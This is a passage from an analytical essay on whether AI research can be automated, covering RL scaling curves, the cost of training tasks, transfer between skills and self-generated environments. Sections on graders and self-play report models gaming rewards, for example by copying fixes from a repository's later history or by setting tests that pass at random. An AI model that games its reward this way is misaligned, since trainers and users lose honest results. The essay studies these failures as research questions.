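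*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two curves. The researchers trained a 14-billion-weight model on 48,000 maths problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Both curves fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. When training continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the maths-only run kept rising along the simpler curve, while the run with both subjects flattened as the S-shaped curve predicted. A company could not have known from the fit to the first 200 steps whether a run would flatten. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning tests than for maths.

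The same study found that training can make mixed groups rarer by reducing the variety of strategies a model tries. Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training on maths. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding question, the model used three approaches before training and the same approach in all 16 answers afterwards. A model that always tries the same approach will tend to pass every time or fail every time. On maths tests, the trained models usually did better with one attempt but solved fewer of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task the untrained model rarely solved, training raised the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

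Results from frontier companies are harder to interpret. Meta reports that its Muse Spark model improved by about the same amount for each tenfold increase in training steps, but it measured this on the problems used for training. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord uses the slopes of published charts for OpenAI's models to estimate that raising a score on a maths competition from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Letting the finished model think for 100 times as long produces the same gain.

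Ord also explains why this poor rate went unnoticed. Reinforcement learning began at about 1% of the cost of pretraining, so a tenfold increase raised the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once the two stages cost the same, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining, which makes training 5.5 times as expensive. In October 2025 he thought leading companies were near that point and that one more tenfold increase would be the last cheap one.

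Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on reinforcement learning is thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. Ord's estimate rests on a few charts from one company, and it assumes that nobody finds a better training recipe, but Khatri and colleagues found several improvements in a single study. If ChinaTalk is right about Claude Opus 5.5, post-training has also kept producing gains since Ord wrote, though nobody outside Anthropic knows how much compute that took.

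All of these studies find diminishing returns in one sense. Even on the simpler curve, if the first 10 points take one unit of compute, the next 10 take nine more units and the 10 after that take ninety more. The studies don't settle whether there is also a ceiling that extra compute can't break. If a company's compute grows tenfold at regular intervals, the simpler curve gives steady progress and the S-shaped curve gives a slowdown, until someone changes the model, the recipe or the tasks, which companies do constantly. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) that such improvements already account for part of the existing trend. Better environments should therefore keep progress near its usual rate and are unlikely to speed it up.

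### When the grader rewards the wrong thing

All of this assumes that a passing score means the model solved the task. Barber and Denain's interviewees said resistance to reward hacking was the most important quality of an environment. A model might search the web for the solution, or find the developers' eventual fix in the repository's later history and copy it. The interviewees said models had become less likely to cheat over the past year, but reward hacking was still their main concern.

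Harder tasks make reward hacking more damaging. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 10% of its rollouts and cheats successfully in another 2%, so one in six rewards goes to cheating. If a harder task has the same loophole but the model solves it honestly only 0.1% of the time, about 95% of rewards go to cheating. The mix of passes and failures still looks useful for training, and the pass rate of about 2% looks acceptable, but the model mostly learns to cheat. These numbers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever difficulty reduces honest success more than it reduces cheating. Millidge's defence of reinforcement learning is weakest here, since he explicitly assumes that the score measures exactly what the trainer wants.

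A grader can also be wrong when nobody cheats. Software tests check whether code works on certain inputs. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests, but some make better engineering trade-offs than others. Project maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is easy to read and whether it will cause trouble later. They would reject many benchmark solutions that pass the tests.

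Training on such tests affects the quality of the code, and it can also exhaust the signal while the model still has something to learn. Suppose sixteen rollouts all pass, but a maintainer would accept only eight. Comparing the two halves could teach the model a lot, but the tests give all sixteen a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero. A grader that distinguishes between them could make the old task useful again. It might be a second model that checks the code against a list of requirements, although the model in training could then learn to write code that satisfies that grader rather than a maintainer.

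Greenblatt expects models to improve faster on work that is easy to verify than on work that is useful in practice, while still becoming very useful. If so, this kind of scarcity would make progress uneven without stopping it, and benchmarks with automatic tests would overstate how much models had improved.

### Why is research taste so hard to grade?

Research taste is the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. In *State of play of AI progress* (2025), Nathan Lambert, who has trained open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, describes how much AI research depends on it. Researchers look through data, build intuitions and sometimes start a large training run on a hunch. He thinks training AI systems to improve narrow scores will make them good at tuning a model, but that this is a different skill from deciding to build GPT-3 or o1.

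Lambert gives an example from Tülu 3, an open project he worked on. The team added a small set of artificial examples to teach a model to follow instructions, and the model also got better at maths and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find. A grader that checked only instruction-following would have missed most of the idea's value.

Finding out whether a choice was good can also take a great deal of compute. Some of Khatri and colleagues' experiments used 16,000 GPU-hours each. If a model proposed sixteen such experiments and a trainer ran them all to score the proposals, that single group would use 256,000 GPU-hours, well over half the compute of their entire study. The trainer would get only sixteen scores, each containing at most 1 bit if it recorded just success or failure. The scores would also be noisy, because chance can make a sensible experiment fail or a foolish one succeed.

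Smaller experiments would use less compute but can give the wrong answer. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that looked better with little compute did worse with more. Small batches, for example, gave better results early in training but worse ones later. A grader based on short runs would have rewarded the model for choosing small batches.

The same study also suggests a partial solution. Because the curves of stable recipes were predictable, the researchers could fit them to the first 8,000 GPU-hours and forecast the result at 16,000. A grader could use such forecasts to halve the compute needed and avoid some of the mistakes that come from judging by early results. A company could also ask a model to predict the results of the company's past experiments, and grading those predictions would take very little compute. Both methods would train useful parts of research taste. But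 extrapolating a curve requires a known measure of success and a predictable recipe, and a company's records cover only the experiments its researchers thought of trying. Neither method would score a decision to pursue an entirely new approach, which may take years to prove right or wrong.

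## Must each research skill be trained separately?

AI research requires other skills besides choosing experiments, and many of them are easier to grade. The number of tasks a company needs depends on transfer, which is improvement on tasks the model never trained on. If practice at one skill improves many others, a company can train the model on whatever is easy to grade, and much of the rest will improve too. Otherwise, the company has to build tasks for every skill.

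### How transfer changes the bill

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI research consists of 1,000 skills. Researchers need the second most common skill half as often as the most common one, the tenth a tenth as often, and so on down to the thousandth. Suppose also that teaching a skill takes 500 tasks at $2,000 each, or $1 million, and that training on one skill doesn't improve the others. A sensible company would start with the most common skills.

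| Skills trained | Total cost | Share of research work covered | Gain per extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10 million | 39% | 3.9 points |
| 100 | $100 million | 69% | 0.3 points |
| 1,000 | $1 billion | 100% | 0.03 points |

Returns diminish steeply here because the company pays the same amount for skills that come up less and less often. The tasks have not become harder to learn from.

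Now suppose the 1,000 skills all draw on the same 50 abilities, such as keeping track of requirements or finding the cause of an error, and that practising an ability in one skill improves it in all of them. The company could then cover all 1,000 skills for $50 million, because training on the common skills would also improve the rare ones.

Rare skills matter more than their share of the work suggests, because a research project needs many skills together. If a project has ten steps, each requiring a randomly chosen skill, an AI system that covers 69% of the work will complete all ten without help only about 3% of the time. At 90% coverage, it will do so about 35% of the time. So the gains from each new skill can look small for years, while people do the steps AI can't, and then rise quickly near the end. AI-human parity compares AI systems working alone with people working alone, so a few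 missing skills could delay it for a long time.

### What data exists for each part of the work?

**Writing code** has by far the most data, thanks to public repositories. The gaps are mostly in qualities that tests miss, such as whether the code will be easy to maintain.

For **designing experiments**, published papers and their code show the designs researchers settled on, but contain much less about the designs they rejected or the pilot runs that changed their minds. An AI company also has records of its own experiments, including many that failed and were never published.

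**Running clusters**, the large groups of chips used for training, produces plenty of logs, but most belong to the few companies that own the clusters. Besiroglu and colleagues use infrastructure engineering as their example of a job that current training covers badly. An engineer has to build systems that keep working when parts fail, and notice when settings that should be identical across machines start to differ. A test that checks whether the system works once, under controlled conditions, misses most of this.

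**Coordinating projects** produces messages, plans and meeting notes, but it is hard to tell from these whether a different plan would have worked better. Mechanize said at its launch that its environments would include coordinating with others and changing priorities after an interruption. Simulated colleagues can provide some of that practice, although they are probably easier to understand than real colleagues under deadline pressure.

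**Choosing problems** is the skill with the least training data. Papers show which problems people chose but rarely which others they considered, and a researcher chooses a problem only a few times a year.

### Fixing one failure at a time

Mechanize's way of building tasks suggests that models have many separate weaknesses. The company explains in a guide for job applicants that its engineers usually find a specific thing the best current models do badly and build a task around it. An engineer spends about a week on each task and has to explain why the models fail, based on many sampled attempts. Typical failures include writing English text directly into an application that supports several languages and adding a feature without updating the documentation. The company has about 35 people, so even if all of them built tasks, they would finish fewer than 2,000 a year.

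If models improve mainly through repairs like these, automating research will require a great many of them. But a company that searches for failures will find them whether or not its repairs also help with other tasks. Learning to update the documentation in one repository may well teach a model to do it in others. The guide also warns that new employees tend to underestimate the models, and advises them to make their first idea ten times harder. Models are evidently good at many things that software engineers don't expect, though the labs may have trained them directly on some of these.

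In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel infers from the labs' spending that models transfer skills poorly between tasks. The labs pay for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. People don't rehearse every program they might need before starting work, and Patel argues that the labs wouldn't bother with this training if they expected models to learn on the job soon. He adds that an automated AI researcher wouldn't need a consultant's skill with PowerPoint.

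He considers the reply that it is cheaper to teach a skill once, during training, than to have the model relearn it for every customer. He accepts this for common tools but thinks most jobs also require company-specific knowledge that no lab can build in beforehand. He also called it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would discover how to give AI that ability, though by June 2026 he was leaving the question open.

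The spending is good evidence that training on other things doesn't teach models to make slides, at least not well enough to sell. It is weaker evidence about research skills. Labs need revenue now, so even a lab that expected to automate research within two years would want its model to make good slides next quarter. The spending also doesn't show whether practice at coding makes a model better at designing experiments.

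### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Reed's argument, published in Transformer in July 2026, is about data that no lab can buy. His list of research skills includes coordinating dozens of parallel projects and improving the systems that generate training data, as well as coding and designing experiments. Much of what people know about the first two is tacit, meaning they use it without having written it down and often couldn't fully explain it. Other knowledge depends on studies nobody has run yet. Reed thinks even a big improvement in sample efficiency wouldn't help, because the model has nothing to learn from yet.

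Tacit knowledge gives human researchers an advantage over AI, so it could delay the point at which AI matches them. Studies that nobody has run give humans no such advantage, because they don't know the results either. Running those studies takes time and computing power whoever does it, which limits the speed of research but doesn't stop AI from matching people at it.

Reed also thinks tacit knowledge would be slow to collect. Suppose every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, wore a camera, narrated their work and answered the AI's questions. He suspects that it would take months of recording just to begin, that the first attempt at training would fail, and that people would then have to work out how to use such unfamiliar data. The example is a little unfair as an objection to the steep view, since a software intelligence explosion doesn't require AI to make chips. But an AI lab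 that recorded its own staff could run into the same delays.

### Does practice at maths or code improve anything else?

Researchers can test transfer by training a model on one subject and measuring it on others. Huan, Li and colleagues did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), using Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion weights that had only been pretrained. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning on maths problems, rewarding correct answers. They trained other copies to imitate a stronger model's solutions to the same problems.

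How training in one subject affects other skills depends on the training method as well as the subject. Reinforcement learning on maths raised a model's score from 29.7% to 40.6% on a coding test and from 42.6% to 57.7% on a test of graduate-level science, and barely changed its score for following instructions (69.2% to 70.0%). A copy of the model trained to imitate long worked solutions did about as well in science, but its scores fell to 21.9% in coding and 42.3% in following instructions.

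Some of these gains probably came from abilities the model already had. On a planning test, its score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, and the copy that learned by imitation reached 68.6%. A model is unlikely to learn that much about planning from maths problems. More likely, training taught it to reason at length and give its answer in the expected form. Frontier models have already learned to do this, so they would gain less from more maths training.

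In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found much less transfer when they started with a model that could already reason step by step. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-weight model on 40,000 problems each, one in maths, one in code, and one in subjects that depend more on knowledge. The maths copy gained 3.1 percentage points on maths tests and lost 1.8 points overall on everything else. It improved at coding, but both it and the coding copy got worse at questions about fields such as law, finance and medicine. As maths training continued, the gap between trained and untrained subjects grew before levelling off.

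Hu and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion, which is that transfer is limited whatever the starting model. When they repeated the maths training with a 3-billion-weight Llama model from Meta, it gained 6.5 points in maths and 1.4 points elsewhere. They also compared 18 published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Scores on untrained subjects fell by 3.2 points on average, but individual results ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24. These models differed in training data and method, so the average is weak evidence of what a careful company could achieve.

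Other experiments give conflicting results even for neighbouring subjects. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that maths training helped with puzzles but often made coding worse. In *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025), maths and coding each improved the other. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8%, although the model stayed poor at the games. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares every pairing of four subjects and finds that training on maths helps the others most, while training on the others does little for maths or makes it worse.

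*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) covers six subjects. The model got better at maths, code and science, which are common in pretraining text, when it trained on other subjects. It got better at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, which are rarer in that text, mainly when it trained on them directly. Even in maths and code, training on other subjects helped much more on easy tests than on hard ones. Research judgement is both hard and rarely written down, so if it follows the same pattern, training on code will improve it little.

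### What carries over between longer jobs?

Research takes many steps in a changing setting, unlike a maths problem, which is a short exercise with one answer. Experiments with agents (models that act in an environment over many steps) are therefore more relevant. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), training in one environment usually improved performance in others. But training small models in BabyAI, a simple grid world, cut their score in WebShop, a simulated online store, from 28.59 to 10.25. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) finds that skills transfer better from environments that give the agent a lot of information to process and require more planning, as most research work does.

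The strongest recent results come from Surge AI, which sells training data and so benefits if a few expensive tasks can improve a model substantially. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 122 billion weights on 363 office tasks. A typical task was to review a company's software subscriptions and recommend which to renew. None of the tasks involved software engineering, yet the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of difficult changes to real code, rose by 5.8 percentage points.

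Ritchie and colleagues compared attempts before and after training and found that the model had become better at keeping the overall goal in mind and checking its work. The share of coding attempts in which it ran a formal test nearly doubled. They hypothesize that the length and structure of the office tasks taught it these habits. They did not train a second copy on short office tasks, which would have shown whether length mattered.

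In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a much larger open model, on 1,700 coding tasks. The model improved on all six outside coding tests, four of which appeared after Surge collected the training tasks. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 60.1% to 64.8%. On SWE-Marathon, where the tasks are to build complete systems that take hours, it solved five of 20 tasks, up from one.

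The original model had usually come close when it failed. On DeepSWE, a benchmark for adding features to existing software, half of its failed attempts passed at least 86% of the tests for the new feature. One task listed 20 requirements, and the model built almost everything but put two functions in the wrong place. After training, it met all 20. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned "a way of finishing work" and little new knowledge about the subject.

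This habit of careful checking could help throughout research, since it matters as much in an experiment as in a software feature. It would also explain how so few tasks can have such wide effects. But all six tests were of coding or other work at a computer terminal. Each result also comes from a single run, though the overall improvement is too large to be chance. Mehta and colleagues didn't train a copy of the model on cheaper tasks for comparison, so they can't show that the experts' work made the difference.

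The gains also fell well short of mastery. On Terminal-Bench 4, one of the hardest of the six, the model went from solving none of the 66 tasks to solving five. That could still help later training a great deal, because reinforcement learning can build on even rare successes. Transfer may therefore reduce the number of examples experts must supply for a new skill, even when the skill still needs its own tasks.

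None of these experiments tested whether training makes a model better at choosing research problems. The evidence suggests that skills share habits that help finish a well-defined job, which covers much of coding, running clusters and carrying out an experiment that someone else has designed. In the invented example, the common skills probably overlap a lot and the rare ones less. A lab would then automate most research work fairly cheaply and spend heavily on the rest.

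### Could AI companies learn from their own researchers?

Davidson accepts that poor transfer could significantly delay the automation of AI research. In Forethought's article, he suggests recording researchers' screens as one way to collect the missing data.

He also points out that AI companies have an unusual advantage because the work they want to automate happens in their own offices. When an AI system handles part of a real project badly, the company can study what went wrong, and its experts can help turn the failure into a demonstration, a test or a new environment. Davidson makes this argument about the explosion itself, but companies can do the same before parity. They can see directly which failures matter to them, which an outside vendor would have to guess. Recording the work is also easier than in Reed's chip factory, since most AI research already happens on computers.

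How much data this would yield depends on the skill. If a lab had 1,000 researchers who each ran 200 experiments and chose four new projects a year, it could record 200,000 experiments annually but only 4,000 choices of project. That is more than twice the number of tasks in Surge's coding run, but those tasks came with graders, which records of past choices lack. Transformer also cautions that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for today's training methods.

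The lab could make its records more useful by asking researchers to write down which ideas they rejected, why, and what they expected each project to find. That would capture some tacit knowledge in a form the lab could check against the results. It would also take up the time of the people whose work the lab most wants to speed up, and the results might not arrive for months. Old projects already have results, but people rarely wrote down the alternatives they considered, and some researchers will have forgotten them or left the lab.

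## Can AI systems make their own training tasks?

The cost argument depends on people making most of the tasks. If a model could write the instruction, set up the environment and produce the grader, a company would pay for computing power instead of experts' hours, and could get more tasks by buying more chips. A rough version of this already works. *CLI-Gym* (2026) used AI agents to break working software so that other models could practise repairing it. This produced 1,655 tasks without human help and used 2.3 billion tokens. At the $15 per million tokens that Mechanize used in its estimate, each task would cost about $21. By comparison, Terminal-Bench, a widely used test of command-line work, has 229 tasks and took 93 human contributors.

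That is good value if the tasks teach as much as the ones experts make for $200 to $2,000. Strong models produced 417 successful attempts at the 1,655 tasks, and the researchers also had to filter out attempts that used shortcuts or solved trivial problems.

### Turning code repositories into tasks

The most common method reuses work that programmers have already done, as Amazon's system does with fixed bugs. *SWE-Next* (2026) uses merged pull requests, which are changes that a project has accepted, and runs the same tests on the code from just before and after each change. The developers of the Laguna coding models kept between 30,000 and 60,000 tasks from about 236,000 such changes, according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). Like Amazon, they kept a task only if its tests failed without the fix and passed with it, and they also filtered for popular, well-written projects.

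Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) give unusually full figures for costs and losses in *daVinci-Env*. They ran a team of AI agents on about 572,000 pull requests from Python projects. One agent searched each repository for installation instructions. Another wrote the recipe for a container with the right software. A third wrote the grading script and added tests where the originals missed something. The system then ran the script with and without the pull request's fix, and another agent checked the logs for tricks such as a script that always reports success. When something failed, the agent responsible got feedback and tried again. This produced 45,320 working environments for $891,000, or about $20 each.

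Many of these were still bad tasks. One bug report named the file and the exact text to change. Another asked for a check of the full commit hash (the long code that identifies a version), but the tests accepted just the first seven characters. Fu and colleagues spent another $576,000 having models attempt the tasks and selecting those of useful difficulty. About 9,000 environments remained, at a total cost of $163 each.

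This is less than vendors charge, but the comparison overstates the automatic method's advantage. Fu and colleagues paid nothing for the bug reports and fixes, which programmers had already written. Vendors also build tasks around things the best current models can't do, which ordinary bug fixes may not test.

Models did learn from the tasks. Fu and colleagues trained models with 32 billion and 72 billion weights to imitate about 13,000 selected attempts, and the models solved 62.4% and 66.0% of SWE-bench Verified, respectively. They beat models trained on an earlier automatic collection, but the researchers did not compare them with models trained on vendors' tasks. Scores rose by a similar amount each time the data grew by the same factor, with no sign of levelling off, so each further point needed more tasks than the last.

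*SWE-Hub* (2026) points out that most of these systems produce only one type of task, often a short repair. *POSEIDON* (2026) turns each scientific workflow it finds in a repository into four types of task. But mining repositories mostly gives a company more of the kind of data it already has plenty of, and little data about research judgement.

### Programs and models that set the problems

In procedural generation, someone writes a program that creates tasks from random settings, so there is no need for a supply of old work. For example, a program that draws seven red stars and four blue ones can also record the answer to "how many are red?". It can make millions of these pictures with almost no compute, and make them harder by adding stars, but they all exercise the same skill. A company could generate endless primary-school arithmetic in the same way, but a frontier model would learn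 nothing from it.

In self-play, a model invents the problems. *Absolute Zero* (2025) has one model both propose tasks and solve them, while an environment checks the results. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, applied the idea to whole code repositories, at Meta. Their model received a repository with its software installed, but no bug reports and no instructions for running the tests. Training then went as follows:

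1. The model works out how to run the tests. It then deletes some code or reverses an old change so that certain tests fail, and weakens those tests to hide the damage.
2. Automatic checks confirm that the tests passed beforehand, that enough of them now fail, and that every altered file contributes to the failure.
3. The same model, now in the role of repairer, sees which tests the first role weakened and makes eight attempts to get the originals to pass. Some failed repairs become new bugs.
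4. Both roles receive rewards, and both update the same weights.

If a fraction $s$ of the repairs succeed, the reward for setting the bug is

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug fails the checks} \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A bug that the model repairs in one of eight attempts earns a reward of about 0.78, while one it repairs in seven of eight earns −0.58. The reward therefore encourages the model to set problems it can only just solve.

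By practising on tasks it made itself, the 32-billion-weight model gained 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it scored higher than a copy that practised on human-written bug reports and tests in the same software environments. Both benchmarks use written bug reports, which the model had never practised on, so its skill carried over to a new form of task. This is the best published evidence that a model's own tasks can match human ones. However, the human tasks came from standard collections of software issues, and nobody has published the same comparison with expensive tasks from a specialist vendor.

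Wei and colleagues limited the model's context to 131,072 tokens, so writing one bug should cost no more than about $2 at Mechanize's token price. Eight attempts to repair the bug could cost another $16, so testing whether a task is good can cost much more than writing it.

The self-play also relied on the researchers' idea of what makes a bug instructive. When the instructions only asked for bugs, the model made one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and improved least. It did best when the researchers told it to remove large pieces of code or undo changes from the project's history. Rewarding it for bugs of suitable difficulty worked barely better than rewarding it for any valid bug.

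The gains also depend heavily on the setting. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built their own version of this method in *SWE-growth* and tried it on a different model, starting from 101 software issues. The model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 29.1%, barely more than the variation between repeated evaluations. Wei and colleagues started from a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, so it may have had more easy improvements left.

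### An agent that built its own environment

NVIDIA went further and had an agent both build an environment and train a model on it. At NVIDIA's request, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote an environment called "star count" that teaches a model to count coloured stars in a picture, using an existing environment about clicking circles as a reference. NVIDIA then gave Codex five hours to train a small vision model to high accuracy on the task by supervised fine-tuning (learning from correct answers). Accuracy rose from 25.0% to 96.9%.

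This is useful engineering, because an agent did setup work that a researcher would otherwise have done. But the 96.9% score measures only how well the model counts stars in pictures drawn by this program. A model could reach it by learning what the program's stars look like and still be unable to count cars in a photograph. The score also doesn't show whether the environment taught anything people need. A better test would use pictures from other sources and compare the model with a copy trained for the same time in an environment made by people.

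Liang and colleagues' results show why it matters to test models on tasks unlike those they trained on. When the researchers increased the number of starting issues from 101 to 1,000, the best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 32.0% to 33.3%. The best score on Terminal-Bench, which did not resemble the training tasks, fell from 17.5% to 16.1%.

### When is checking easier than solving?

A model can set itself problems it can't already solve, because some problems are easier to create than to solve. Multiplying two large primes, for example, is much easier than factoring the result. A model can make software tasks in a similar way, by deleting a function from a working program and setting the task of restoring it. The original code is one correct answer, and the program's tests can be used to check others.

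This works best when a machine can check the answers. A proof checker can go through a formal proof line by line, however long the proof took to find. Software tests can check a bug fix in seconds or minutes. A company can also measure speed by running two versions of a training program on the same chips, confirming that they give the same results and comparing the times. Speed tasks would suit a good deal of AI research, because making training cheaper is a large part of it. A company could draw such tasks from its own code.

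Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the available checkers, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom. In their reading, self-improvement was stronger where the checker was stronger, though they warn that many of the papers are only months old. The results they collected from the lower end of the ranking are discouraging. When a model writes both code and the tests for it, the tests tend to share the code's mistakes. On a benchmark of instruction documents for agents, documents written by people raised pass rates by 16.2 points, while those written by language models gave no measurable gain. Instruction documents differ from training tasks, but writing either well requires knowing what the learner lacks.

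A checker can show that an attempt passed the tests, but somebody still has to decide whether the tests measure the right thing and whether the skill is worth learning. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that checking a generated simulator or set of tests may bring back much of the supervision that automation was meant to remove. Barber and Denain's interviewees had already described quality control as the main bottleneck for human-made tasks.

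Research judgement is the hardest skill for AI systems to make training tasks for. A model could invent a thousand simulated research projects, each with several possible experiments, but it would also have to decide which experiment would have worked. If it got that wrong, the model being trained would learn the wrong lesson, and no quick test would reveal the mistake. Automatic task-making is therefore easiest for coding, where companies already have plenty of data, and least effective for the skills whose absence is most likely to delay AI-human parity.

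### How self-made tasks go wrong

AI systems that write their own training tasks can produce near-duplicates. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in self-play, where one model writes maths questions for another. An earlier system, R-Zero, penalised questions with similar wording, but only within the current batch. Its question-writer could repeat questions from earlier rounds, or turn a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels that needed the same calculation. Performance typically stalled or fell after three rounds. R-Diverse converted each question into a short program for solving it and penalised questions whose programs resembled earlier ones. With this change, a 4-billion-weight model kept improving for five rounds. Its average score on maths tests rose from 42.6% to 52.6%, compared with 49.1% with R-Zero. Better filtering evidently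 helps, although five rounds is a short run.

In *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote small Python programs and predicted what they would print. In some runs, it made 16 predictions for each program, and the reward for each prediction was the share of the 16 that agreed with it. The model could then earn the full reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. A simple filter prevented this by running each program twice and rejecting any that crashed or gave two different outputs. With the filter, accuracy rose from about 14% to around 70%, even in runs that rewarded agreement. Without it, programs with unpredictable outputs filled the training data and drove accuracy below 1% in every run, including those that graded predictions against the program's real output.

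When the filter let through 40% of the bad programs, accuracy on the trained task fell to 0.4%, but the average over a broader set of tests stayed near its starting level, so the damage was easy to miss. Even with the strict filter, which gave the best results, learning eventually stalled. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposed programs entered the training data, mainly because the others were the wrong difficulty for the model. Loosening the filter did not help. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks, which would restore some dependence on other people's data.

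Tasks that a model sets for itself can be too hard or too easy to learn from. Liang and colleagues examined 63 groups of four attempts at bugs that a model had set for itself. Only 13 groups contained both a success and a failure, which GRPO needs in order to learn from a group. In 47 groups every attempt failed, and in three every attempt passed. Larger groups would have contained both outcomes for some of these bugs, since a model with a 10% pass rate on a task fails four times in a row about two-thirds of the time, but they require more compute.

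Their remedy was to use a second model as a teacher. It solved 17 of the 47 failed tasks at least once in four attempts, and the student learned from its solutions before returning to reinforcement learning. This raised the SWE-bench Pro score to 31.7%, compared with 29.1% for self-play alone. The teacher was considerably stronger than the student, and the company with the best model has no stronger model to use as a teacher. However, a teacher slightly weaker than the student also helped, because it could solve some tasks that the student couldn't. With that teacher, the student solved 208 of 688 tasks, up from 195.

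*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) notes that difficulty is even harder to judge without a reliable checker, because the pass rate is then a poor measure of it. A pass rate can mislead even when the checker works. In Go, a player wins by beating the opponent, so both players have to keep improving. But a model rewarded for setting problems of a certain difficulty can earn that reward without teaching the solver anything. Wei and colleagues explain that it could write a test that passes at random 20% of the time, or set longer and longer multiplications forever. They recommend basing the problems on large collections of real code and not training the problem-setter so hard that it discovers these strategies. Limiting the training is a significant concession, since the appeal of self-play is that more compute should keep producing progress.

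### Would better environments produce a jump?

In September 2025, some people expected a sudden improvement once AI companies replaced their poor training environments with good ones. Greenblatt replied that the trend already included such improvements. In his view, a steady trend is made of many advances that each feel enormous to the people working on them, and progress would slow without the next one. He counted perhaps two breakthroughs in twenty years that had clearly broken the trend: deep learning at scale, and possibly the large-scale pretraining that began with GPT-1.

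He also considered whether AI systems would soon build the environments themselves. He argued that they would help people build mediocre environments before they could build good ones alone, so the benefit should arrive gradually. He guessed that engineers take a few days to make a new class of good environments, and that AI might do such work reliably in about three years.

A reader of the same essay on Redwood Research's blog asked Greenblatt why his forecast didn't give more weight to a possible feedback loop, in which a model builds environments that make the next model better, and the next model builds better environments still. The reader also asked how sure he was that models were years away from building something like the software that lets GPT play Pokémon. In the essay, Greenblatt accepted that such a loop could work and compared it to AI automating AI research generally, but he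 didn't expect it to have much effect on overall progress soon.

The disagreement depends on whether automation makes tasks cheaper once or keeps making them cheaper. If it cuts the cost of a task to a tenth once, a company can buy ten times as many. Fu and colleagues' results suggest that each tenfold increase in data raises scores by a fixed amount, so the company would get one such rise. For progress to keep accelerating, each new model would have to lower the cost of useful tasks faster than its own improvement makes them harder to find.

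Experiments published since then mostly support Greenblatt. In Liang and colleagues' main experiment, the SWE-bench Pro score rose by 1.7 points in the first round after the initial warm-up and by 1.5 in the second. The best score from any later round was only 0.3 points above the second round's. Starting with more human-written issues allowed more rounds of improvement, so outside material kept the process going. R-Zero and the system built by Pu and colleagues also stopped improving. None of these systems showed the larger gains in later rounds that a self-reinforcing process would produce.

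The reader was right that agents would soon start building environments, though counting stars is far simpler than playing Pokémon. The experiments also used fairly small models, and each kept its training method fixed. A frontier company can bring in a stronger model, a better method and more compute between rounds. Its automatically generated tasks may be much better than the published ones, and outsiders would have little way to know.

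## What happens when human data runs out as a source of improvement?

In the published experiments, models that wrote their own tasks kept improving for longer when people supplied more material at the start. Forecasts of rapid progress may also depend on human material. They assume training will keep becoming more efficient at the past rate, and companies may have achieved much of that rate by finding better text, examples and tasks made by people. In Forethought's article, Davidson writes that his own forecasts have been too aggressive if data becomes much harder to improve once AI does the research.

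### How fast has training become more efficient?

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a company can match last year's model with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. The name is a little misleading, because better data also raises efficiency.

The usual starting estimate for algorithmic progress is about 3x a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, scored on how well they predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older text collection. It found that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This estimate covers only pretraining.

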